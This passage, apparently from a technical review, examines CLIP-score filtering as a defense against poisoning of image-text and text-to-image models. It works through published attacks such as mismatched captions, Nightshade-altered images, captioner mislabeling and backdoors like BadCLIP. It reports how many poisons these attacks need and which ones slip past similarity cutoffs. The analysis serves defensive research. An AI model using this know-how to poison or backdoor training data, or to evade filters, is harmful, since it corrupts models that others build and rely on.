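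Most of these captions are not false. A book's title is a reasonable caption for its cover, even if it teaches a model little about what things look like. *T-MARS* reports a manual check of 500 LAION pairs. In 20.7 percent, printed text was the only thing in the image that matched the caption. In another 19.1 percent, both the text and the rest of the picture matched. Only 3.7 percent had no connection between image and caption, typically because the original image was missing. That is still about 40 times the rate of bad captions that LAION's team found in its own check of LAION-400M, so estimates of how many mismatches get through depend a good deal on who checks the pairs and when.

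A high CLIP score can mean that the caption describes what the picture shows, or that CLIP has picked up some other link between the two. Both cases can produce the same score, so a pair that passes the cutoff may still have a false caption.

Lin and colleagues also tested these pairs as training data. They grouped pairs by how much the score changed after all text was removed from the images, then trained small models on 3 million pairs from each group. Pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had a high original average of 0.376, but the model trained on them classified only 0.9 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly. Pairs whose score rose had an original average of 0.319, and their model reached 18.1 percent. *InfCLIP* (2026) reports a similar pattern for CLIP scores in general, with training data from the middle of the score range producing better models than data from the very top.

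The bias can also grow from one model to the next. On synthetic images of single words against a blank background, OpenAI's CLIP gave an average score of 0.317 when the caption was the same word. A newer CLIP model trained on LAION's filtered data gave 0.368. Filtering with the newer model would probably favor images with printed words even more.

### False matches without printed text

Mismatched pairs can also score high for reasons other than printed words. Mahmoud and colleagues show a living room captioned "The Best Places to Stay in Kaikoura, New Zealand", which scored 0.30, and a construction site with a caption about an evacuation and a closed road, which scored 0.31. Both scored higher than the correctly matched swimming pool and Sphinx pairs. No cutoff can sort these four pairs correctly, because any cutoff low enough to keep the Sphinx pair also keeps the two mismatched ones.

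They attribute this to CLIP's training data, which included many pairs whose text gives the place or occasion of a picture instead of its content. These mismatches are fairly mild, since each caption plausibly comes from an article that the photo illustrates, whereas a deer and a truck have no such link. The four pairs were also chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs.

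### Three repairs

Researchers have proposed several ways to make the score depend more on what the picture shows. *T-MARS* finds the areas of an image that contain writing, fills them with the average color of the surrounding pixels, and scores the masked image against the original caption. It only has to locate the text, not read it, so it uses about a tenth of the compute needed to compare the words with the caption. The model still trains on the original image.

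Yu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, use a simpler method: they score a mirror image of the picture. OpenAI did not train CLIP on mirrored pictures, so CLIP is bad at recognizing backward writing, but a mirrored dog still looks like a dog. Mirroring lowered one pair's score from 0.478 to 0.144. The original score was far above the cutoff for the top 3 percent of DataComp's pool.

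*Sieve* scores a pair by comparing its caption with generated descriptions of the image. A captioning model produces eight descriptions from the image alone. The software deletes stock phrases such as "a photo of", which would make unrelated sentences look alike. A language model then measures how similar each description is to the original caption, and the highest similarity becomes the score. The Sphinx pair scored 0.91 and the New Zealand living room pair 0.12. These scores are on a different scale from CLIP's, so they can be compared only with each other.

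*T-MARS* and *Sieve* both report results on DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, with the benchmark's fixed training budget.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score, top 30% | 38 million | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| CLIP score after masking text | 25 million | 33.0% | 36.1% |
| Generated captions alone | 24 million | 29.4% | 34.6% |
| Generated captions combined with CLIP score | 24 million | 30.3% | 35.4% |

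Masking gave the largest gain, at 5.7 points on ImageNet. The 6.5 points reported in the paper's abstract come from combining masking with another filter. On the pool of 1.28 billion pairs, filtering with generated captions alone averaged 52.3 percent, slightly below the 52.9 percent from filtering by CLIP score. Combining the two raised the average to 54.6 percent, so the captioning model adds information but does not replace CLIP.

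The gain from mirroring is harder to measure. Yu and colleagues found that the mirrored score beat the ordinary one whenever they kept 40 percent of the pairs or less, but they trained only one model for each setting. Their main results combine mirroring with a second image-text matching model, so mirroring's share of the improvement is unknown. They added that model because some poor pairs still passed. One, captioned "Steam user avatar image", had a mirrored score of 0.274, well above their cutoff of 0.19.

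All three methods have drawbacks. Of the 500 pairs in the hand check, masking removed 95 of the 103 that matched only through printed text. It also removed 76 of the 234 that had fitting captions and no text in the image. Masking could not have changed those images, so they were removed because CLIP gives some good pairs low scores. Models also have fewer examples from which to learn to read text. Mahmoud and colleagues saw weaker results on tests with digits and printed sentences, and Yu's team put images with digits back into the training data to make up for a similar loss.

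### What accuracy leaves unknown about poisons

The researchers judged all these repairs by the quality of the resulting models. They did not plant false captions and count how many the filters removed, and a filter's gain on ImageNet, whether six points or zero, doesn't show how many it would remove. The 300 poisons in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor experiment would be about one in 127,000 of the 38 million pairs that the plain CLIP filter kept, and their poisoned models showed no significant loss of accuracy.

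The hand check comes closest to a direct test, since it included about 18 pairs with no connection between image and caption. But the published breakdown groups these with pairs whose images contain irrelevant printed text. Masking removed 29 of the 67 pairs in the combined group, so it could have caught anywhere from none to all of the unrelated pairs.

The photo of a deer with a truck caption has no writing in it, so masking would leave its score unchanged, and mirroring would probably change it little. Generated captions look more promising, because a captioning model would presumably write about a deer, which wouldn't match the truck caption. None of the three methods would give a reason to remove the school bus with the checkerboard sticker, since its caption is true. Poisons designed to score normally are a harder test than either example.

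## An early test on Flickr and PASCAL captions

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2023) planted false captions in a training set and tried to remove them with a similarity cutoff. The attack failed on the filtered data. But the dataset was small and tidy, the false captions were badly wrong, and the researchers knew which pairs were poisoned.

### Sheep captions on aeroplane photos

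The attack targets image search. A search engine built on CLIP turns the user's words into a vector and returns the images with the most similar vectors. Yang and colleagues wanted searches about sheep to return photos of aeroplanes, including photos the model had not seen in training.

The team combined two collections of photos, with about five captions per photo. Flickr30k has about 32,000 photos from the website Flickr, and PASCAL has 1,000 photos, 50 in each of 20 categories. The training set contained all of Flickr30k and half of PASCAL, about 161,000 pairs, and the other half of PASCAL was the test set. The poisons were 125 pairs that joined captions about sheep to photos of aeroplanes, or 0.08 percent of the data. The team fine-tuned (trained further) the victim model, OpenAI's ViT-B/32, on the training set for ten passes.

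The test half contains 25 sheep photos with five captions each, which gives 125 searches over 500 images. For each search, the team recorded the rank of the highest-placed aeroplane. They also reported Hit@10, the share of searches with an aeroplane among the top ten results. After poisoning, the average best rank was 2.2, and Hit@10 was 0.936, or 117 of the 125 searches. Even a poisoning rate of 0.03 percent, about 50 pairs, brought the average best rank to 6.

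### Results with a cutoff of 0.20

For the defense, Yang and colleagues scored every pair with ViT-B/16, another of OpenAI's CLIP models. It had not trained on the poisoned set, so it had not learned the false captions. The team used cosine distances, which are converted to cosine similarities here. Clean pairs centered on about 0.25 and poisoned pairs on about 0.15. The filter dropped every pair below 0.20, and the team fine-tuned a fresh ViT-B/32 on the rest.

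| Model and searches | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | Average best rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on poisoned data, sheep captions | 0.280 | 0.864 | 0.936 | 2.2 |
| Trained on filtered data, sheep captions | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 49.6 |
| CLIP before fine-tuning, sheep captions | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 47.9 |
| Published "clean" comparison | 0.024 | 0.088 | 0.200 | 51.0 |

Yang and colleagues compare the filtered model with the last row and note that the filtered model's hit rates are even lower than a clean model's. But the numbers in that row match an earlier baseline that used randomly chosen test captions as searches. Some of those captions were presumably about aeroplanes, which would explain the higher hit rates. CLIP before fine-tuning is a better comparison because it was tested with the sheep captions, and its results are almost the same as the filtered model's. The small difference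 means little, because over five runs of the experiment CLIP's average best rank before fine-tuning was 83.6, with a standard deviation of 20.2.

The filtered model handled ordinary searches almost as well as a model trained on clean data. It found the right image for a caption in its top ten results 97.0 percent of the time, compared with 97.1 percent for the clean model. For finding the right caption for an image, the figures were 97.8 and 98.4 percent.

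Yang and colleagues report neither poison recall nor clean loss, so the test shows that the defense worked but not how many pairs of each kind it removed. Their other results allow a rough guess at recall. About 50 poisons were enough to bring aeroplanes close to the top, and the filtered model shows no sign of the attack, so probably far fewer than 50 of the 125 poisons survived. That would put recall well above 60 percent. The ordinary search results are little help in estimating clean loss, because the victim model could already match images with captions before fine-tuning. The filter might have removed much of the new data without making the model noticeably worse.

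The filter also faced only one attack. Yang and colleagues planted 1,420 poisons in COCO, a larger set of captioned photos, by pairing captions about boats with photos of dogs, but they report no filter test there. (Li and colleagues reran the team's attack on COCO in 2026, and a CLIP-score filter removed 99.68 percent of the poisons at a clean loss of 4.74 percent.)

Sheep and aeroplanes are also an easy pair of categories to tell apart. The team tried the attack with every combination of PASCAL's 20 categories and noticed that many photos outside the "person" category show people. One photo in the "chair" category has the caption "Two girls in pink and blue outfits." If an attacker gave such a photo another caption about people, the pair would count as a mismatch by category, but the caption might describe the picture well, and a similarity cutoff would then be unlikely to drop the pair.

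### How recall depends on the cutoff

An illustration with invented curves shows what the missing figures might look like. Suppose that the clean scores and the poison scores each follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, centered on 0.25 and 0.15 as in the experiment. Suppose also that each curve has a standard deviation of 0.03, so that about two thirds of its scores lie within 0.03 of the center. This spread is an assumption, not a measurement. For a cutoff $\theta$,

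$$\text{poison recall}(\theta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta-0.15}{0.03}\right),\qquad \text{clean loss}(\theta)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta-0.25}{0.03}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a point $z$ standard deviations from its center. The table applies these formulas to a training set of the same size as the real one.

| Cutoff | Poison recall | Poisons left of 125 | Clean loss | Clean pairs dropped | Precision |
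|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 75% | 32 | 0.4% | 600 | 13% |
| 0.20 | 95% | 6 | 5% | 7,700 | 1.5% |
| 0.22 | 99% | 1 | 16% | 25,600 | 0.5% |
| 0.28 | nearly 100% | 0 | 84% | 135,700 | 0.1% |

As the cutoff rises, the filter discards more clean pairs for each additional poison it removes. Raising the cutoff from 0.17 to 0.20 discards about 280 clean pairs per additional poison removed, and raising it from 0.20 to 0.22 discards about 3,800. Whether the second increase is worthwhile depends on how many poisons must remain for the attack to work. Six poisons would probably have little effect in this experiment, but 32 might still move aeroplanes up the results.

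The threshold in the last row is the same as LAION-5B's cutoff for English captions. But LAION scored its pairs with ViT-B/32, so the row doesn't predict what LAION's filter would do to this dataset.

The results are sensitive to the assumed spread. With a standard deviation of 0.02, a cutoff of 0.20 would remove 99.4 percent of the poisons and 0.6 percent of the clean pairs. With 0.04, it would remove 89 percent of the poisons and 11 percent of the clean pairs. Real scores also may not follow a normal curve, and small departures from it matter most among the few highest-scoring poisons, which determine how many pass the cutoff.

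### Choosing a cutoff without known poisons

The cutoff of 0.20 lies midway between the two centers, which can only be plotted with knowledge of which pairs are poisoned. Yang and colleagues recognize that a real defender would not have this knowledge. They suggest labeling a random sample of pairs by hand and using it to choose the cutoff, but they do not report trying this.

The advice would be hard to follow at their own poisoning rate. A random sample of 1,000 pairs from their training set would contain 0.77 poisons on average and would have a 46 percent chance of containing none. Finding ten poisons would require labeling about 13,000 pairs. At the 0.01 percent rate of Carlini and Terzis's backdoor, a sample of 1,000 would contain 0.1 poisons on average.

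*LEMoN* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 100 to 500 labeled examples were enough to tune a method that looks for wrong captions by combining the CLIP score with a comparison between each pair and similar pairs in the dataset. This figure is more encouraging, but the situation was much easier because 40 percent of the captions in those tests were wrong, so even 100 labeled examples included about 40 wrong captions. Finding 40 poisoned pairs in the sheep and aeroplane data would require labeling about 52,000 pairs, nearly a third of the whole set.

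A defender can control clean loss without any labels. When poisons are this rare, removing the lowest-scoring 5 percent of all pairs removes about 5 percent of the clean pairs. In the illustration, that rule sets the cutoff at 0.20, which gives a recall of 95 percent. The defender would know the clean loss in advance but not the recall, which depends on how far below the clean pairs the poisons score.

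A defender can estimate recall on poisoned pairs by giving images the captions of other images and measuring what share of these pairs score below a proposed cutoff. Swapping captions takes little effort, so a defender could test thousands of pairs. Zhang and colleagues created their wrong captions this way, and suggest that settings tuned on such errors may transfer to real ones. Random swaps are probably a fair substitute for sheep captions on aeroplane photos, but they would overstate recall against an attacker who picks false captions that nearly fit.

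Hand labeling also finds more bad pairs at the bottom of the ranking than in a random sample. Zhang and colleagues looked for real errors this way, checking the 200 images in each dataset that their method ranked most suspicious. In the illustration, about 70 of the 200 lowest-scoring pairs would be poisons, while a random 200 would contain 0.15 on average. Labeling the lowest-scoring pairs could therefore reveal an attack, but it would not show how high the best-disguised poisons score. On web data, file names and other useless text would also crowd the bottom of the ranking.

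Web data makes the original advice easier to follow in one way, because a random sample already contains ordinary wrong captions. In the *T-MARS* check of 500 LAION pairs, 3.7 percent had unrelated images and captions. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 would contain 37 such pairs, which could also serve as stand-ins. But in many of the pairs *T-MARS* found, a placeholder graphic had replaced the original image, and a placeholder with a genuine caption may not score like a real photo with a false one.

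### Human-written captions and web text

People wrote the Flickr30k and PASCAL captions to describe the pictures. Yang and colleagues call the texts simple single sentences about one kind of object, such as "A white sheep and a black sheep in a field." CLIP rarely gives such a caption a very low score when it is paired with the right photo, so a cutoff can be fairly close to the average score of clean pairs without removing many of them.

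Web alt text is much less consistent, and many untampered pairs score as low as deliberately mismatched ones. A filter must therefore drop more clean pairs to remove the same share of poisoned pairs.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the CLIP score separates correct captions from mismatched ones in four datasets. They replaced 40 percent of the captions with captions from other pairs. In some tests, the replacement shared a noun or a category with the original. The table shows how often a randomly chosen mismatched pair scored lower than a randomly chosen correct pair. Guessing would give 50 percent.

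| Images | Text | Wrong pair scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k photos | Descriptions | 94.8% |
| COCO photos | Descriptions | 93.8% |
| Movie posters | Plot summaries | 85.1% |
| Chest X-rays | Radiology reports | 64.1% |

Everyday photos with literal descriptions are the easiest case. None of the four datasets consists of web alt text, but the movie posters resemble it in that a plot summary belongs with its poster but doesn't describe what the poster shows. The two curves in the illustration would give 99 percent on this measure. They may therefore be too optimistic even for Flickr photos if the wrong captions are less obviously wrong than a caption about sheep on a photo of an aeroplane.

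### Moving a cutoff to another scorer

The cutoff of 0.20 applies to scores from ViT-B/16. In DataComp's pool, the same cutoff would remove roughly 15 percent of pairs if the scores came from ViT-B/32 and nearly half if they came from ViT-L/14. Gadre and colleagues also report average scores from both models for four outside datasets.

| Dataset | ViT-B/32 average | ViT-L/14 average | Difference |
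|---|---|---|---|
| CC12M (cleaned web captions) | 0.306 | 0.268 | 0.038 |
| RedCaps (posts from Reddit) | 0.281 | 0.240 | 0.041 |
| Shutterstock (stock images) | 0.314 | 0.273 | 0.041 |
| YFCC15M (Flickr users' captions) | 0.262 | 0.198 | 0.064 |

Subtracting about 0.04 from a ViT-B/32 cutoff would convert it to a ViT-L/14 cutoff reasonably well for the first three datasets, but the result would be too strict for the Flickr captions. The ViT-L/14 scores are also more spread out, so no single subtraction can be right for both high and low cutoffs.

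A defender who changes scorers can instead rescore the data and choose the cutoff that drops the same share of pairs. This keeps clean loss about the same, but recall can still change because some scorers separate right from wrong captions better than others. The 64.1 percent for X-rays came from BiomedCLIP, which was trained on a broad range of biomedical images and text. Zhang and colleagues got 88.4 percent with CheXzero, which had been trained on correctly paired X-rays and reports from the same collection.

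### A scorer that is still in training

A different team, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, tried the filter on web captions, and it failed. They trained a CLIP model from scratch on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions and scored the pairs with this victim model rather than a fully trained one. They did the scoring during the model's first pass through the poisoned data, when the gap between clean and poisoned scores is widest. They call this a "cheating experiment" because they set the cutoff from the known poisons. The table shows how much clean data is lost at each level of recall.

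| Share of data poisoned | Clean loss at 75% recall | Clean loss at 85% recall | Clean loss at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 15.7% | 23.3% | 38.1% |
| 0.01% | 44.3% | 62.3% | 87.7% |
| 0.1% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 99.55% |
| 0.5% | 95.8% | 96.3% | 97.1% |

They then trained models on the two filtered sets that had lost less than 30 percent of their clean pairs. The results table gives an attack success rate of 58.3 percent for both, though the paper's text gives 53.84 percent. Without a filter, the rate was 93.75 percent. Removing 85 percent of the poisons did not stop the attack, which targeted individual images and so needed only a few poisons.

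Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman conclude that this kind of filtering does not work when a model is trained from scratch. Their figures support a narrower conclusion: they are good evidence against letting a model filter its own training data, but the experiment doesn't test a finished CLIP model on web captions. An independent scorer gives a pair the same score however many other poisons are in the data, so the share of clean pairs lost in catching 75 percent of the poisons should be about the same in every row. Instead it rises from 15.7 percent to more than 95 percent, most likely because the scorer had already begun to learn the false captions, and learned them faster when there were more of them. In the two most heavily poisoned sets, the scorer removed clean pairs at a higher rate than poisons, which is worse than discarding pairs at random.

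## The Nightshade tests of mismatched captions and altered images

In 2024 a team at the University of Chicago presented Nightshade, a tool that artists can use to alter their pictures before posting them online. Artists use it to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. A text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written prompts, learns to draw the wrong thing if its training data contains enough of the altered pictures, so Nightshade is a poisoning attack. The Nightshade paper tested a similarity filter against this attack, which keeps captions accurate, and against a simpler attack that uses false captions.

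### Two ways to turn a car into a cow

In both attacks, the attacker chooses a word and an unrelated thing for the model to draw instead. In one of the team's examples, the model draws a cow whenever the prompt mentions a car.

The simple attack pairs captions about cars with ordinary photos of cows. About 500 to 1,000 of these pairs were enough for the attack to work. They are mismatched in the same way as the deer with the truck caption, so most of them should have low CLIP scores.

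The Nightshade attack pairs a photo of a car with a caption about a car, but changes the photo's pixels so slightly that people still see a car. The image generator trains on compressed features that an encoder extracts from each picture, and the altered photo's features resemble those of a cow. The model learns to link the word "car" with cow features, although the data contains no cow with a car caption. About 100 altered images were enough, and 50 gave a high chance of success in the car-to-cow attack on Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. Li and colleagues discuss several kinds of poison, including matched-caption poisons such as Nightshade images. If the scorer's image encoder still produces a vector typical of cars, the pair will score like any other well-captioned photo.

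Such small numbers of poisoned pairs can work because even a huge dataset has relatively few pictures of most subjects. The team calls this concept sparsity and measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION chosen for its attractive pictures. A poison aimed at the word "car" competes mainly with clean pictures of cars, no matter how many pictures of other things are in the dataset.

### Results at a clean loss of 10 percent

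The team scored poisoned pairs together with clean LAION pairs and used a cutoff that removed 10 percent of the clean ones.

| Poison | Image and caption | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched captions | Photo of a cow, caption about a car | 89% | 91% |
| Altered images | Altered photo of a car, caption about a car | 47% | 63% |

Removing the altered images that the filter caught lowered the attack's success rate by less than 4 percentage points. The filter caught a much larger share of the altered images than the 10 percent of clean images it removed, so the alterations did affect the CLIP score, but not enough for the filter to stop the attack.

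The team attributes this result to the scorer and the image generator relying on different features. A scorer learns to match pictures with captions, so it depends mostly on broad content, such as whether a picture shows a car. The generator's encoder learns to compress pictures so that the model can rebuild them accurately, which requires fine detail. An alteration designed to change the encoder's features may therefore have little effect on the scorer's. The team suggests that a developer could build a custom scorer that responds to the same alterations as the generator, but left this for later work.

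### How many poisons survive

If an attack needs $N$ poisons to reach training, an attacker facing a filter must plant about

$$\frac{N}{1-\text{recall}}$$

of them. The table applies this to the two attacks.

| Poison | Enough without a filter | Share that survives | Needed with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched captions | 500 to 1,000 | 11% | about 4,500 to 9,100 |
| Altered images | about 100 | 53% | about 190 |

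An attacker who plants 1,000 mismatched captions has 110 left after filtering, well short of the 500 that this simple attack needs. One who plants 300 altered images has 159 left, which is more than enough according to the team's results. To make up for the samples the filter removes, an attacker has to plant about nine times as many mismatched captions in the simple attack, or about twice as many altered images in the Nightshade attack.

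The simple attack needs 5 to 10 times as many poisons as Nightshade without the filter and 24 to 48 times as many with it, so an attacker who expects a similarity cutoff has more reason to alter images. Someone who controls web pages could still supply 9,100 false captions by attaching them to ordinary photos automatically, though thousands of similar captions from a few websites might be easier to notice by other means.

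These counts assume that the surviving poisons are as harmful as the ones removed. For altered images, the small drop in attack success supports this assumption. The assumption is more doubtful for mismatched captions, because the pairs that pass the filter are those whose captions fit best, and they may be weaker poisons. If they are, an attacker would need more than 9,100 poisons.

### What the missed poisons imply for LAION's filter

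The clean pairs in this test had already passed LAION's cutoff, which is 0.28 for English captions in LAION-5B. How the results apply to that cutoff depends on which model scored the pairs. The Nightshade paper describes it only as an alignment model, a general term for models such as CLIP, without naming a version.

If the team used ViT-B/32, as LAION did, every clean English pair would have scored at least 0.28, so a cutoff that removed the lowest tenth of them must have been higher than 0.28. The 11 percent of mismatched captions that the team's filter missed would have scored above that cutoff, so LAION's own filter would have let them in, along with any poisons that scored between 0.28 and the cutoff. LAION's filter would then have caught at most 89 percent of the mismatched captions.

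The same reasoning gives a worse result for altered images, because filtering raw web data at 0.28 would remove a larger share of clean pairs than of altered images. At least 53 percent of altered images would score above that cutoff, but only about 30 percent of the pairs in DataComp's unfiltered pool do. If altered images made up 0.01 percent of the raw pool, they would make up almost 0.018 percent of the filtered dataset. Altered images score higher because a Nightshade user starts with a recognizable picture and a fitting caption, which is better than most of what a web crawl collects.

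If the Nightshade team used another version of CLIP, its cutoff is harder to compare with LAION's and need not be stricter. A pair that scores above 0.28 with ViT-B/32 may rank near the bottom with a different model. The sheep and aeroplane test gives one reason to suspect a different scorer. Mismatched pairs in that test centered on a score of about 0.15, so it would be surprising if one in nine of the Nightshade team's mismatched pairs scored above 0.28 with a similar model. Another possible explanation is that some captions partly fitted their new images. For example, "a car parked in a green field" describes most of a photo of a cow in a green field.

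### Precision when poisons are rare

A precision of 91 percent suggests that nearly everything the filter removes is poisoned, but this would not be true of a web dataset. With $P$ poisoned pairs, $C$ clean pairs, a recall of $r$ and a clean loss of $f$,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rP}{rP+fC}$$

Suppose a billion pairs include 100,000 mismatched-caption poisons, a rate of 0.01 percent. At the published rates, the filter removes 89,000 poisons and almost 100 million clean pairs. Only about one in 1,100 removed pairs is a poison, a precision of about 0.09 percent.

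Rearranging the formula shows what mixture of pairs would produce the published figure:

$$\frac{P}{C}=\frac{f}{r}\cdot\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{0.10}{0.89}\cdot\frac{0.91}{0.09}\approx 1.1$$

The test set must have contained about as many poisoned pairs as clean ones. The same calculation for altered images gives about 0.36 poisoned pairs per clean pair. The two precision figures therefore seem to come from different mixtures, which makes the drop from 91 to 63 percent misleading. With the mixture implied for mismatched captions, precision for altered images would have been about 84 percent. Lower recall accounts for only about 7 of the 28 points, and the difference in mixtures accounts for the rest.

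The next table keeps recall and clean loss at the published values and changes only how common the poisons are.

| Poisons in the data | Precision, mismatched captions | Precision, altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0009% | 0.0005% |

At such low precision, the rejected pairs are of little use for finding out whether an attack took place. Nobody can check 100 million pairs by hand, and at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain no poisoned pairs.

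Checking the rejected pairs one subject at a time could help, because both attacks concentrate their poisons on a single word. Suppose that 99,000 clean pairs and 1,000 mismatched-caption poisons mention cars. At the same recall and clean loss, the filter would remove 890 poisons and 9,900 clean pairs, so about one in twelve rejected car pairs would be poisoned. An investigator who checked a few dozen would probably notice images of cows with captions about cars. But nobody knows in advance which word an attacker has chosen, so the investigator would have to repeat the check for thousands of subjects. The check would also be less useful against altered images, which look normal to a person.

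### A retest with the opposite result

Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What's Pulling the Strings?*, again tested a CLIP-score filter on both kinds of poison. They used 500 image-caption pairs about dogs from the SBU Captions dataset and an older version of Stable Diffusion. One attack used Nightshade to give dog photos the features of cats. The other replaced "dog" with "cat" in the captions and added a trigger phrase.

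They compared the CLIP score with three other measures. The first uses Stable Diffusion's features to compare each training image with a picture generated from its caption. The second is the training loss, which measures how badly a model's predictions fit each example. The third is ConceptLens, the team's own detector.

| Measure | Nightshade images caught | False captions caught | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
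| CLIP score | 89.4% | 77.2% | 19% |
| Similarity to a generated picture | 100% | 26% | 16% |
| Training loss | 16% | 18% | 11% |
| ConceptLens | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |

Here the CLIP score caught more of the altered images than of the false captions, the reverse of the Nightshade team's result. The higher clean loss doesn't explain the reversal. If clean and poisoned scores follow bell curves of equal width, increasing the clean loss from 10 to 19 percent in the Nightshade test would raise recall to about 63 percent for altered images and 95 percent for false captions.

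The choice of poisons probably accounts for part of the difference. A dog photo with a cat caption is a milder mismatch than a cow photo with a car caption, because dogs and cats are both furry pets and often appear in the same surroundings. Chang and colleagues also replaced the original captions with "a photo of a dog" when they prepared the poisons. If the clean pairs kept their longer, more varied captions, the CLIP scores may have reflected the change of wording as well as the altered pixels. The retest used only 500 pairs on one subject, so it is weak evidence that CLIP scores can stop Nightshade, but it does suggest that recall depends heavily on the subjects and captions tested.

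The comparison with generated pictures supports the Nightshade team's explanation. When the defender measured similarity with the image generator's own features, every altered image stood out. But this measure caught only about a quarter of the false captions, far fewer than the CLIP score did. It also requires generating a picture for every caption, which would take a great deal of computation for a billion pairs.

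ConceptLens uses ALBEF, a model that processes an image and its caption together, and combines three measurements from it: the similarity between image and text, the model's confidence when it predicts a hidden word in the caption, and the parts of the image that the model connects with that word. The detector learns the normal range of these values from clean pairs and flags pairs that fall outside it. A builder using an untrusted web crawl may not have clean pairs for every subject.

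The 0.4 percent clean loss also needs a larger test, because it represents only two of 500 pairs. If the rate held for a billion pairs with 100,000 poisons, ConceptLens would remove about 4 million clean pairs, and 2.4 percent of the pairs it removed would be poisoned. That precision is about 27 times that of the CLIP filter in the earlier calculation.

ConceptLens has the same weakness as the CLIP score when both the image and the caption are genuine. Chang and colleagues trained an image generator on pictures of Pepsi with captions that said only "cola", and it began to produce Pepsi logos for prompts that didn't mention the brand. They acknowledge that their detector could not filter out these pairs.

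### Detecting the alteration itself

Another approach ignores the caption and looks for traces of Nightshade in the pixels. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) report in *LightShed* that their detector recognized 99.98 percent of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. It can also remove the alteration, so a dataset builder could keep the picture.

The method relies on the fact that anyone can download Nightshade and run it on their own pictures. According to LightShed's project page, the system learns the characteristics of the alterations from publicly available poisoned examples. The researchers report that one model can recognize alterations made by several tools, including Glaze, which the Nightshade group made to prevent imitation of an artist's style. But the detector looks for known techniques, and its results on them don't show how well it would detect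 an alteration designed to evade it.

Even a very low false-alarm rate matters at web scale. If LightShed wrongly flagged one clean image in 10,000, it would flag about 100,000 clean images in a collection of a billion. If the collection also contained 100,000 Nightshade images, about half of the flagged images would be clean. LightShed's precision would still be over a thousand times that of the CLIP filter on altered images.

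In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) studied why these alterations are detectable when the picture looks almost the same. They made three altered versions of each of nine pictures, one with Nightshade, one with Glaze, and one with both in turn, and examined the features that LightShed computed for all 36 images. The images grouped mainly by what they showed, with each original close to its altered versions. Within each group, though, the Nightshade version was distinguishable from the original.

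Martin and colleagues found the clearest traces in the network's middle layers, while many parts of its deeper layers barely responded. The alterations also followed the picture's structure in regular patterns, unlike random noise. This fits the view that Nightshade changes detailed features much more than overall content, which helps explain how an image can pass a similarity cutoff but still be easy for a specialized detector to identify. But the researchers examined LightShed's features instead of CLIP's, so the evidence is indirect, and the sample was only nine pictures.

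LightShed would not catch the simple attack, because the cow photo with the car caption is unaltered. A builder who wanted to stop both attacks would need to check each image for alterations and compare it with its caption.

### When a model writes the captions

Many developers no longer train image generators on the original web captions. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes training sets in which a vision-language model has written a detailed caption for each image. This should defeat the simple attack, because the model would describe the cow photo as a cow and the false caption about a car would never reach training.

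Replacing alt text with generated captions also gives attackers a new way to use altered images. Wu and colleagues, whose team includes several of Nightshade's developers, study alterations that make the captioning model describe an image wrongly. The image may arrive with accurate alt text, but the developer's own software then replaces that text with a false caption, turning the pair into a mismatched-caption poison.

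A CLIP score computed from the original alt text would not reveal that the new caption is wrong, because the alt text was true. The developer would have to score the image again with the new caption, and the cutoff would help only if the alteration had not misled the scorer in the same way as the captioning model. There is a real risk that it would mislead both, because many captioning models use an image encoder from CLIP or a similar model.

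## A 2026 comparison across nineteen attacks

The Flickr and Nightshade experiments each tested a similarity cutoff on only one or two attacks, using different data and cutoffs. In 2026, Li and colleagues ran a CLIP-score filter against nineteen attacks as a baseline for their own poison filter, TraceGuard. The CLIP-score filter caught nearly all the poisons in six attacks and few in the other thirteen.

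### The data and the cutoff

Eight of the 19 attacks target models such as CLIP that match images with text. Nine target vision-language models, which write captions or answer questions about a picture. The other two were originally used to poison image datasets that had no text, so Li and colleagues gave each image a caption made from its class name. The training sets range from 512 to 591,753 examples, and none is a raw web crawl like DataComp's pool.

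The team took the poisoning rates from the original papers and does not list them. It also doesn't state which CLIP model computed the scores for this filter or where the cutoff was, but the results imply a rule. If a share $p$ of the training set is poisoned, a filter with recall $r$ and clean loss $f$ removes

$$p\,r+(1-p)\,f$$

of all pairs. The attack BadCLIP++ poisons 0.3 percent of the data, and the filter had a recall of 26.3 percent and a clean loss of 4.9 percent, so it removed 5.0 percent of all pairs. In the TokenSwap attack, half the data is poisoned. Recall was 6.3 percent and clean loss 3.9 percent, which gives 5.1 percent. The filter therefore seems to have dropped the lowest-scoring 5 percent of each training set, however much poison the set contained.

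Because this rule removes a fixed share of pairs, it limits recall when many pairs are poisoned, to at most 10 percent when half are. Working backward from the formula suggests that TrojVLM also poisoned about half its data and BadMLLM more than a quarter, which would limit recall to about 10 and 18 percent respectively. Low recall in these three attacks is therefore weak evidence against the CLIP score itself.

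| Attack | Training data | Poison recall | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Poisoning | Conceptual Captions | 100.0% | 4.8% |
| MM-Poison | COCO | 99.7% | 4.7% |
| BadCLIP | Conceptual Captions | 97.7% | 3.6% |
| Patch Backdoor | Conceptual Captions | 97.4% | 4.6% |
| VL-Trojan | MIMIC-IT | 96.6% | 4.6% |
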